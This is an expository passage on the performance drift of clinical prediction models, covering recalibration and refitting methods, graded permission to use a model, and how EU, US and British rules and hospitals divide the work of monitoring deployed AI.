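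The regression that researchers use to diagnose drift also supplies the two smallest repairs. If p is the old prediction and logit(p) is its log-odds, the corrected prediction p′ is given by

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p).

To shift only the intercept, the hospital keeps b at 1 and estimates a. In EuroSCORE's final figures for Great Britain and Ireland, average predicted mortality was 7.6 per cent and actual mortality was 2.8 per cent. The log-odds of these are −2.50 and −3.55, so a is about −1.05. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20 per cent, the shift lowers the log-odds from −1.39 to −2.44, which is a risk of about 8 per cent.

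This value of a is an approximation, because shifting each patient's risk and then averaging gives a different result from shifting the average risk. Suppose 80 per cent of patients had a predicted risk of 3 per cent and the rest had 26 per cent, which also averages 7.6. A shift of −1.05 would lower the average only to 3.0 per cent. Reaching 2.8 requires a shift of −1.14, which turns the 20 per cent prediction into 7.4. In practice, software finds the exact value from the individual predictions.

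The slope b corrects predictions that are too spread out. The COVID-19 model above had an average slope of 0.50. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a prediction of 90 per cent becomes 75 per cent, and a prediction of 10 per cent becomes 25 per cent. Neither adjustment changes the AUC as long as b is positive.

Shifting a model's intercept can correct the total number of cases it predicts while leaving some patients' risks overestimated, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*. Their model predicts serious damage to the heart's arteries in children with Kawasaki disease. To give it more examples to learn from, they raised the share of such cases in the training data from 2.4 to 49 per cent, so it predicted about 18 times too many. Shifting the intercept brought the ratio of observed to predicted cases from 0.054 to 1.00, which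 was bound to happen because they estimated the shift on the same patients. The slope stayed at 0.94, and the model still overestimated the risk for the children it rated most at risk.

Refitting a model can change its weights relative to one another, whereas adjusting the slope multiplies them all by the same number. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* compares the two methods on a model for couples starting fertility treatment. The slope adjustment multiplied every weight by about 0.75, which reduced the weight for injecting a sperm directly into the egg, compared with ordinary IVF, from 0.216 to 0.161. Refitting the model reduced that weight to −0.006, eliminating the apparent advantage of injection.

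Britain's QCOVID models, which estimate the risk of catching and dying from COVID-19, were updated more extensively. *Dynamic Updating of Clinical Survival Prediction Models in a Rapidly Changing Environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers refitted the original model on data from the second wave, then extended it to account for vaccination. Without vaccination status as an input, a model would give the same risk to a vaccinated and an unvaccinated person who were otherwise alike, and adjusting its intercept would not change that.

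### Choosing the smallest adequate repair

According to the review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, if a model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are wrong, recalibration often does about as well as a larger repair. If it ranks them poorly, it may need new weights or new predictors. This is a good starting point, but refitting won't help if the AUC fell because the patients became more alike.

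*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* sets out a more formal method, the closed testing procedure. It first tests whether a refitted model fits the new data significantly better than the original. If not, the original stays. If so, the procedure tests the refitted model against the original with only a new intercept, and then against the original with a new intercept and slope. It chooses the first of these two that the refitted model does not significantly outperform.

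The test uses twice the difference in log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits. Suppose the model has 15 parameters and the log-likelihoods are −200 for the original, −186 with a new intercept and −178 after a refit. The refit improves on the original by 2 × 22 = 44, above the 5 per cent limit of 25 for 15 extra parameters, so the model needs some repair. The refit improves on the version with a new intercept by only 2 × 8 = 16, below the limit of 23.7 for 14 extra parameters, so the hospital should change only the intercept.

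A hospital cannot determine from a statistical test why the predictions went wrong. If a faulty analyser caused the drift, the hospital should repair the analyser. Refitting would adjust the model to the faulty readings, and the predictions would go wrong again once an engineer fixed the analyser. Yousef and colleagues therefore treat retraining as an option after investigating the cause, rather than as an automatic response.

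### When retraining makes a model worse

Retraining a model on the newest data can be risky because there may be too little of it. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested this on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built it on data from 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, testing each update on the next quarter's patients. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival), so lower is better.

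| Strategy | AUC | Calibration slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.791 | 0.118 |
| New intercept | 0.605 | 0.758 | 0.113 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.113 |
| Closed testing | 0.575 | 0.118 | 0.116 |
| Refit on the latest quarter | 0.570 | 0.021 | 0.118 |
| Refit on the latest eight quarters | 0.602 | 0.761 | 0.113 |

(The middle four strategies used only the latest quarter's data.)

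Refitting on a single quarter made the calibration slope much worse and lowered the AUC. The refit had to estimate 15 parameters from about 60 deaths, so it mostly fit noise, whereas shifting the intercept required estimating only one. With eight quarters of data, refitting was about as good as recalibration, but no better.

Closed testing is meant to prevent needless refits, but it selected a refit in five of its 12 updates and also performed badly. A hospital with few events should probably decide in advance not to refit.

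Quick updating would be harder in practice than the study suggests. To update the model for patients who had transplants in the second quarter, the researchers used the one-year survival of first-quarter patients, which a hospital would not yet know. The model also predicted poorly throughout. About 13.2 per cent of the patients died, so giving every patient that same risk would have produced a Brier score of 0.115. The original model scored worse than that, and the best updated versions scored only slightly better. When a model performs this poorly, a hospital should consider replacing or retiring it instead of updating it every quarter.

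Other comparisons reached similar conclusions. Tanner and colleagues report that earlier studies found no single best method. Refitting was unstable when the new data contained few events, and recalibration did as well or better when the effects of the risk factors had not changed. Refitting on recent data can also build a temporary change into the model as if it were lasting, along with any distortion from patients whom doctors treated because of the model.

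Bayesian updating combines old and new data, so a hospital need not choose between them. Suppose a risk factor's coefficient in the hospital's old model was 0.50, with a standard error of 0.10, and the new data alone give 0.90, with a standard error of 0.20. Averaging the two estimates, each weighted by one over its squared standard error, gives 0.58. If the hospital thinks the old estimate is out of date, it can divide the old standard error by a forgetting factor. A factor of 0.5 doubles that error to 0.20, so the two estimates count equally and the updated coefficient is 0.70.

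*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (2021) proves that updating methods of this kind can be guaranteed to have an average loss not meaningfully worse than that of the unchanged model. In simulations, recalibration cut an index of calibration error from 0.828 to 0.265, and a fuller revision raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.800. The guarantee is valuable to a hospital that fears an update will make predictions worse, but it covers only the average, so an update could still harm a small group.

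### Yearly updates of QRISK

QRISK, which British doctors use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, is a rare example of a regularly maintained model. Its developers published the first version in 2007 and QRISK2 in 2008. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* reports that they then recalibrated QRISK2 every year to the latest records. They also widened its age range from 35–74 to 25–84 and replaced two levels of smoking with five. By contrast, *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) notes that about 13 years passed between EuroSCORE and its successor.

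A yearly update can still leave a model years behind. Jenkins and colleagues explain that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over a five-year period, a model fitted to all five years matches the middle of the period. If the risk instead falls by 5 per cent a year and a model pools ten years of data evenly, it is calibrated to about five years ago and predicts about 29 per cent too many events. Updating the model each year moves the ten-year window forward without reducing this lag.

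*An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions* (Pate, van Staa and Emsley, 2020) used the records of nearly 3.9 million patients in England to test a model built in the same way as QRISK3. The model was fitted to patients who entered the study before 2010, and it substantially overpredicted risk for those who entered later. Adding the calendar date as an input lowered the average predicted five-year risk from 1.28 to 0.83 per cent for women and from 1.91 to 1.27 per cent for men, and greatly improved calibration.

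If the risk had fallen only because more people took statins, lowering the predictions would have been dangerous, since doctors might have withheld the drug that was keeping the risk down. Pate and colleagues checked for this by estimating what the risks would be without statins. Accounting for the date still lowered the predictions by about a third. However, other drugs or changes in recording could explain part of the trend, and Pate and colleagues advise against changing practice until researchers have repeated the study on other data.

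An earlier study, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, found that 62 per cent of the women and 51 per cent of the men with a predicted ten-year risk of at least 10 per cent, the threshold for offering statins, would fall below it if the trend were included. This could affect almost 4 million people across England.

### Updating when an alarm goes off

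Levy and colleagues set their COVID-19 survival models to update automatically whenever the monitor raised an alarm. Updating only the intercept, a single number, cut the main model's calibration error from 0.119 to 0.021. Adjusting the slope as well cut it to 0.016, and re-estimating the weights cut it to 0.014, so the intercept accounted for most of the improvement. They chose to adjust the intercept and slope, partly because this requires data from fewer patients than re-estimating the weights.

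More ambitious updates could do harm. With a model made of boosted decision trees, the most extensive re-estimation lowered the AUC from 0.762 to 0.736, while a new intercept left it at 0.759. (A new intercept can't reorder patients within one period, but it can change how patients from different periods compare.)

Few other models have so many patients and outcomes that are known within 28 days, so most could not correct themselves this quickly.

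Alarms can also reduce the number of updates. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study by Davis and colleagues of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, monitoring led to one retraining and two recalibrations, which produced better calibration than leaving the model alone or retraining it every year.

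### Building a model that decays more slowly

Developers can also try to make a model last longer before it needs repair. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called ADAPT, which prepares a model for a range of possible futures. It fits a separate model to each past year and to the current year, then forms weighted mixtures of them. It keeps the mixtures that still predict reasonably well on current patients and treats them as the possible futures. It then chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across those futures.

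ADAPT was tested on predicting suicide attempts within a year, using records of mental health patients at a Boston hospital group. The records spanned a change in diagnosis codes and the start of the pandemic. The table shows how much of its advantage over guessing (AUC minus 0.5) an old model had lost, compared with a model trained in the year of the test.

| Training method | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
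|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| All past years pooled | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| Current year only | not given here | over 17% |

If a new model has an AUC of 0.85, a 7.7 per cent loss lowers it to about 0.82 and a 17 per cent loss to about 0.79. On patients from 2020, ADAPT models trained in earlier years had an average AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.829 for models trained on a single year. Another cautious method lost only 5.2 per cent after eight years, but it started from a lower AUC, so slow decay alone is a poor reason to choose a model.

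The results show only how well ADAPT ranks patients. The researchers trained and tested it on a sample with 20 patients without a suicide attempt for each patient with one, far from the real proportion, so the study can't show whether ADAPT's probabilities stay calibrated. Xiong and colleagues also assume that future changes will broadly resemble past ones, and say that something unprecedented, such as a new pandemic, would need other measures. ADAPT could justify re-validating less often, but a hospital would still have to re-validate.

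### Permission that depends on the evidence

If reliability comes in degrees and depends on context, "the model is validated" is too vague to act on. A hospital could instead make a claim with dates and limits, such as "In 2024 and 2025, version 3 of the model predicted 118 deaths among 5,000 adults who had planned heart surgery here, and 110 died. We have not tested it on emergency surgery. This validation expires at the end of 2026, or sooner if we change the model, its inputs or the definition of the outcome."

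Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic laboratory that limits its claims in a similar way. The laboratory uses a speaker recognition tool to compare voices on robbery calls with recorded interviews. It may report a result only under conditions for which the tool has been validated, such as a certain recording length and language and no strong disguise. Outside those limits, staff follow rules on when to abstain. The tool can be highly reliable for the laboratory's purposes without working on every recording.

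The permitted use can then follow the evidence. A hospital might define four levels:

| Permission | Evidence | What staff may do |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Recent local results meet the minimum standard for all the intended patients, allowing for sampling error | Act on the output as the protocol describes |
| Restricted | Results are good for some patients but poor or missing for others | Use the model only for the patients it predicts well |
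| Advisory | Evidence is old or inconclusive, with no sign of serious harm | Record their own judgement first, then consult the output |
| Suspended | Errors have passed a stop threshold, or a change has made the old evidence irrelevant | Work without the output while the model runs silently for testing |

The heart surgery model in the example would be permitted only for planned operations. Suppose the hospital then tests it on emergency surgery, where it predicts 20 deaths and 20 patients die. With so few deaths, the true ratio of observed to predicted deaths could still be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.5. This result might justify advisory use for emergencies while the hospital collects more cases.

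A hospital that requires 90 per cent accuracy could lower a model's permission level when estimated accuracy drops below 88 per cent and restore it only above 92, so that chance variation doesn't keep moving the model between levels. If an error could kill someone, the hospital should suspend the model first and investigate afterwards. It also needs a plan for working without the model, and Yousef and colleagues recommend having a way to return to the previous version if an update goes wrong.

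### A reporting checklist

A hospital has to know more than the accuracy of the process to set a level of permission. Ferrario and colleagues provide a minimal checklist of 14 items for predictions that a person and an AI make together.

The hospital defines the process by stating its intended use, the cases outside that use, and the conditions that should make staff abstain or ask for help. It also describes how staff consult the AI and settle disagreements, who may use it, and what training they need. Finally, it justifies its choice of target, labels and inputs.

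The checklist's performance section includes the error rates of the person, the AI, and the two working together, with separate results for relevant groups of patients. The checklist also covers how staff should respond to uncertain predictions and whether any advantage of working together has lasted. The remaining items are fairness, monitoring, incident reports, responsibility, version control, and the triggers for evaluating or rebuilding the model.

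The checklist also includes the cost of using the AI. Ferrario and colleagues define

net gain = reduction in error − λ × cost,

where the reduction is measured against whichever of the two does better alone, and λ is the smallest improvement the institution will accept per unit of cost. Suppose a doctor and an AI together cut the error rate by 2 percentage points but need three extra minutes per case, and the clinic requires half a point per minute. The net gain is 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the arrangement is worthwhile. If drift reduces the improvement to 1 point, the net gain becomes −0.5, even though the pair still makes fewer errors than either alone.

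The checklist makes it harder to hide missing evidence, but it sets no minimum scores and doesn't require an expiry date for the performance figures. A hospital could complete every line with results from 2019. Adding the dates of the data and an expiry date for the claim would fix this with very little extra work.

### Would grading let weak systems linger?

An obvious worry is that a bad model will be left in "advisory" use because nobody then has to admit it failed, and that busy staff will follow it anyway while it stays on the screen. Existing practice gives this worry some support. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models that hospitals and clinics had put into use. Only 27 per cent had been externally validated, and only 13 per cent had been updated after being put into use. Some of the others may have been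 too new to need an update, or had updates that nobody published, but the figures don't suggest regular maintenance.

Allowing only approval or withdrawal has the same weakness. If the only possible response is to switch a model off, people who depend on it will be reluctant to act on moderate evidence of decline. Restricting the model to patients for whom it still predicts well is easier to agree on and can happen sooner. Ferrario and colleagues recommend tighter limits on use and stronger oversight when gains are small or fragile, so a model with a lower grade should be checked more.

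Grading works only if permission to use a model expires by default. A hospital could allow a model at the advisory level for six months, then suspend it unless people have gathered better evidence or someone justifies an extension. There should also be a minimum standard for receiving any grade, such as predicting better than assigning every patient the average risk. Under that rule, the original lung transplant model would have been suspended.

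Automatic expiry will sometimes remove a good model because nobody paid to test it again. Small hospitals would suffer most, since one that performs 500 heart operations a year, with 3 per cent mortality, would need almost seven years to record 100 deaths. Such a hospital could pool its results with those of similar hospitals and check locally for obvious differences. If it can't, an advisory grade fairly reflects its limited evidence about the model.

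## Who has to keep checking deployed systems, and do they?

An expiry date on a model has no effect unless someone is responsible for enforcing it, which could be the company that makes the model, the hospital or bank that uses it, or a regulator. In late 2026, the rules divide this work differently across countries and industries, and most of the EU's new duties have not begun.

Many of these rules separate monitoring from formal reassessment. Monitoring should detect a loss of performance whatever its cause, while a formal reassessment usually begins only when someone changes the product.

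### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that these are either systems with listed uses, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, or AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market its "provider" and an organisation that uses it a "deployer".

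The European Commission's *Article 3* defines post-market monitoring as everything a provider does to collect and review experience of its system in use, so that it can tell when it needs to immediately correct or prevent a problem. *Article 72* requires providers to gather and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Some of the data may come from deployers. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risk, and medical device makers can build it into the monitoring that device law already requires. *Annex 4* requires the provider's technical file to include the monitoring plan.

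The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers. A hospital must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for a model that predicts heart attacks over ten years. And because the hospital's monitoring follows the provider's instructions, it may do few checks if the provider asks for few.

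These duties cover changes in the world as well as changes in the product. Article 3 defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A sepsis alarm can lose some of that ability because its patients have changed or, arguably, because doctors have redefined sepsis. The monitoring rules do not mention the other kind of decay, in which a model works as well as before but a test it once passed is no longer good evidence.

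The Act requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, only after a "substantial modification" (copy of the Act at Springlex, 2024). This means a change to the system that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A disease becoming rarer or a hospital getting a new scanner does not count, because the system itself has not changed.

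This could discourage providers from updating their models. Suppose a disease becomes rarer and a company's model starts to overestimate the risk. If the company leaves the model alone, it needs no new assessment, although it may be failing in its duty to monitor and correct the model. If it retrains the model in a way that it hadn't planned and that affects compliance, it needs a new assessment. The company can avoid this by including future recalibrations in its original plan, but it has to foresee what kind of repair the model will need.

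None of this yet binds anyone in practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The postponement formally covers the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk and sets their requirements. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it has no high-risk systems to apply to until the classification takes effect.

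The Omnibus also dropped the Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline. Providers can therefore fit a plan to their own organisation, but buyers may find it harder to compare plans.

The exemption for older systems matters more for models that decay because, as EuroSCORE showed, a model can drift even if its design doesn't change. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. The provider can even keep selling new copies of the unchanged design. A private company could therefore use an unchanged hiring model from 2027 for years without the Act's monitoring duties ever applying to it. A medical model would still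 be subject to device law. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

### Medical devices in the United States and Britain

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates models that count as medical devices. A maker normally has to apply again to make significant changes to an approved device, which is slow if the model needs regular updates. To address this, the FDA uses predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, the maker states in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will make them and how it will validate the result, according to *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026).

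Suppose a company has a plan that lets it re-estimate the weights of its sepsis alarm's model once a year. Each new version must reach an AUC of at least 0.80 on 5,000 recent patients and predict the number of cases to within 10 per cent. If a version passes, the company can release it without a new application. If it fails, the company keeps the old version in use or withdraws it. The plan doesn't cover adding a new blood test as an input or switching to a new definition of sepsis.

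Such a plan makes it easier to repair a model that has become less reliable. But it permits updates without requiring them, so a company that never checks recent results could hold an approved plan and never use it. Al-Horani and Tadesse also argue that these plans suit expected, limited changes better than the unpredictable drift in real hospitals. The FDA stresses monitoring systems while they are in use, and members of Congress have proposed bills on oversight, but no US law requires an independent audit of clinical AI.

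In Britain, a device needs approval from a body designated by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) before hospitals can use it, and its performance needs monitoring afterwards. Nash and colleagues report that the MHRA plans extensive reforms, including clearer standards for monitoring devices already on the market. They also find no established framework for deciding who is responsible for an AI's errors. Instructions for radiology tools typically make the clinician responsible for every decision, which is hard to apply to a tool that works without a clinician. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital trust.

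### Banks

Banks have managed the risks of statistical models for much longer than hospitals have managed those of AI. In April 2026, three US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under the new guidance, a bank should validate a model, normally before first use, and then monitor whether it still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. If performance differs meaningfully from expectations, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

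Three features of the guidance would be useful in hospital rules. It treats a new use of an old model as a new risk, which would have covered Vanderbilt's decision to apply its suicide-risk model to far more patients. It calls for banks to monitor the models they buy as well as those they build. It also bases how often they monitor models partly on whether new modelling approaches are available. This last feature comes closest to addressing the second kind of decay, because a better method can show that an old model, or the evidence for it, is no longer good enough.

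However, the guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because regulators consider them new and quickly changing. For now, each bank has to devise its own controls for these systems. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about them.

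| Rules | Who has to check | What leads to a new assessment | Do outside changes count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The provider, with deployers monitoring use | An unplanned change to the system that affects compliance or alters its purpose | Yes for monitoring, no for a new assessment |
| FDA, devices with a change control plan | The manufacturer | A significant change to the device outside the plan | The FDA stresses monitoring, but the plan covers only changes to the product |
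| US bank guidance (not enforceable) | The bank, including for models it buys | No fixed trigger; poor performance, a new use or a change to the model may justify one | Yes |

### The responsibility vacuum

Written rules do not show whether anyone is checking deployed systems. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 people who work on putting AI into health care, nearly all in the United States. Ten were clinical informaticists, who manage the use of data and software in patient care. The others were clinicians, computer scientists, and specialists in law or ethics. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and the researchers looked for themes across the transcripts.

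Nearly everyone Owens and colleagues interviewed knew that models drift, yet the study found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining them, even at large academic hospitals that build their own. An informatics chief at one major centre recalled that about five years earlier nobody there monitored anything. The centre then settled on one check a year, just to have something in place. Staff at another centre compared a tool's performance at some later point with the published figures, but this would not show whether those figures had become the wrong standard.

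People often found failures by luck. One interviewee, a computer scientist, had worked at an institution whose laboratory computer system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. This was an ordinary IT fault, but a model using those results would have received wrong inputs for just as long. Another interviewee described how a whole ward can miss a pattern of errors when one nurse sees a tool fail for an unusual kind of patient, a second nurse sees the same thing months later, and each assumes it was a one-off.

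When Owens and colleagues asked who should do the monitoring, interviewees tended to name somebody else. A machine learning researcher thought it was not a researcher's job and doubted that overstretched hospital IT teams could take it on. IT staff are usually busy keeping existing systems running. Doctors see the outputs but lack the time and training to measure a model's performance, and one legal expert compared relying on them to taking every player except the goalkeeper off a football pitch. Anyone who does learn the job may soon leave for better pay, taking the knowledge with them.

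Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum and suggest that it is partly strategic, because an institution may escape liability for harm it did not know about. The interviews are stronger evidence of the vacuum than of this motive. They show people who knew about drift and felt pressure to adopt AI quickly to avoid being left behind. But a hospital without money or trained staff would behave in much the same way as one that preferred not to know.

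The study also can't show how common the problem is. It recruited people through personal contacts, academic websites and recommendations from other interviewees, and all of them did some academic research. They may be unusually alert to failures, but they mostly know well-funded institutions, and one legal expert feared that a model could break in a small community hospital without anyone noticing. The review found that only 13 per cent of 56 models in use had been updated, which is consistent with the interviews. However, it counted published models rather than hospitals, and a hospital can test a model every month without needing to update it. Some hospitals do check their models. Vanderbilt, for example, monitors its readmission and suicide-risk models monthly.

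The FDA cannot oversee all of this monitoring because it has limited jurisdiction over much of the AI that hospitals use. One interviewee proposed copying the American rules for hospital laboratories. Under those rules, a laboratory must validate a test locally even if the FDA has approved it, undergo inspections, and appoint a director who is the single point of contact. The director can delegate the work but remains responsible for documenting it. The proposal fits the problem well because the interviewees had ideas for monitoring but nobody whose job it was to do it.

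### When nobody reads the X-ray

In many hospitals, some checking happens as a by-product of ordinary work. A radiologist who reads an X-ray alongside an AI tool will notice some of its mistakes, and the hospital can later compare the two sets of findings. Hospitals would lose this check if the tool reported on X-rays without a radiologist.

Nash and colleagues examine a proposal for an AI to report normal chest X-rays by itself and pass the rest to a radiologist. The proposal is attractive because Britain has about 30 per cent fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. But radiology departments control quality partly through discrepancy audits, which look for disagreements between readings of the same image. If no radiologist reads the images that the AI reports as normal, the audits have no second reading to compare with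 the AI's.

The dangerous errors are the ones that go unnoticed. Radiologists would still read every X-ray the AI flagged, so they would find its false alarms. But an X-ray with a missed tumour would be reported as normal, and the error might be discovered only when the patient returned with worse symptoms. Nash and colleagues think adverse event reports would not be enough to catch such cases, because staff seldom file them for medical devices.

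They suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. How many the radiologists would need to read depends on how rare the misses are. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month, of which 3,000 are abnormal, and the AI catches 99 per cent of the abnormal ones and correctly clears half of the normal ones. (In the studies that Nash and colleagues cite, tools set to catch over 99 per cent of abnormal X-rays cleared between 28 and 67 per cent of normal ones.) The AI would call 3,530 X-rays normal, including 30 abnormal ones.

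If the AI's sensitivity then falls to 97 per cent, the number of misses triples to 90. A monthly sample of 200 would contain about 1.7 misses before the change and 5 after it. A hospital that raised an alarm at five misses would detect the change in a given month only a little more than half the time. A monthly sample of 1,000, with the alarm set at 15 misses, would detect it about 99 per cent of the time, but would use up 28 per cent of the readings the AI was meant to save. Combining five monthly samples of 200 would give similar evidence and use up about 6 per cent of those readings, but it would take five months.

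The sample could also serve other purposes. Radiologists who see only difficult cases may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and trainees need normal images to learn from, so Nash and colleagues suggest giving both groups some of the X-rays that the AI labels normal. A trainee's reading would be a weaker reference standard, though, so an experienced radiologist should settle any disagreements.

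The audit problem is still hypothetical in Britain. Nash and colleagues explain that autonomous reporting is unlawful there because the regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off the report. A tool from Oxipit already has European certification for autonomous reporting of X-rays with no abnormality. If Britain changes its rules, a sampling plan with a stated size and alarm limit would be a sensible condition of approval, because it would replace the check that human sign-off now provides automatically.

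### Continuous checking and small hospitals

Al-Horani and Tadesse want hospitals to replace occasional validation with continuous assurance, in which software monitors a model constantly and each warning has a set response. Staff would investigate after a yellow alert, recalibrate the model after an orange one, and return to an earlier version after a red one. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose a review if the AUC falls by more than 5 per cent, the calibration slope moves by more than 20 per cent, or the Brier score rises by more than 15 per cent. They also recommend retraining every 6 to 12 months, on at least 5,000 patient encounters.

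The case for continuous checking is strongest where a model makes many predictions, mistakes have serious consequences and outcomes arrive quickly. But the proposed limits would need work before a hospital relied on them, and Al-Horani and Tadesse tell each institution to adjust them to its own patients and tolerance for risk.

None of the three performance limits directly tests whether the average predicted risk is right. In Great Britain and Ireland, EuroSCORE kept a good AUC while it increasingly overestimated mortality. If every patient had received the average prediction, the Brier score would have improved over those ten years, from about 0.040 to 0.030, because deaths became rarer. A chart of observed against expected deaths would have shown the overestimation.

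Another of their triggers could cause needless retraining. The population stability index compares the share of patients in each category, such as an age group, with its earlier share:

PSI = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

If the proportion of patients over 65 rises from 30 to 55 per cent, the index is about 0.26. Al-Horani and Tadesse recommend an investigation above 0.1 and retraining above 0.2. Investigating would be better above either threshold, because a model that predicts well for both age groups needs no retraining, and the lung transplant study showed that refitting on too few cases can make a model worse.

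A small hospital that performs 500 heart operations a year would need ten years to collect the minimum of 5,000 encounters, so it could not retrain a model every 6 to 12 months on its own data. Monitoring also costs small hospitals more per patient. If monitoring a model properly costs £40,000 a year regardless of the number of patients, a hospital that makes 100,000 predictions a year pays 40 pence for each, while one that makes 2,000 pays £20.

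Sharing the work would help with both problems. Ten small hospitals could pay for one statistician and one set of software together, and a federated service like the one tested at two British trusts would let them compare results without exchanging patient records. But they would all have to run the same version of the model. Al-Horani and Tadesse warn that when institutions adapt a model locally, they create many variants that are difficult to oversee together. A pooled accuracy figure would then be an average across different models, and might not match the accuracy of any one of them.

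The provider is an obvious candidate to run such a service, since it supplies every hospital and the AI Act will require it to collect performance data anyway. But it has a commercial interest in good results. The bank guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get things changed. A service owned jointly by the hospitals or run by a public body would meet that standard more easily.

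A small hospital can also spend less by monitoring its low-risk models less. The bank guidance lets a bank do little more than list its minor models and watch for signs that they have become important, and the AI Act likewise makes monitoring proportionate to risk. A model that predicts missed appointments can wait for an annual review, but one that decides who gets a scan needs more frequent checks. Even with a shared service, each hospital still needs someone who knows when the scanner changed, can arrange second readings for a sample of cases, and has the authority to switch the model off. A hospital that can't spare anyone for this should not let the model make high-stakes decisions.
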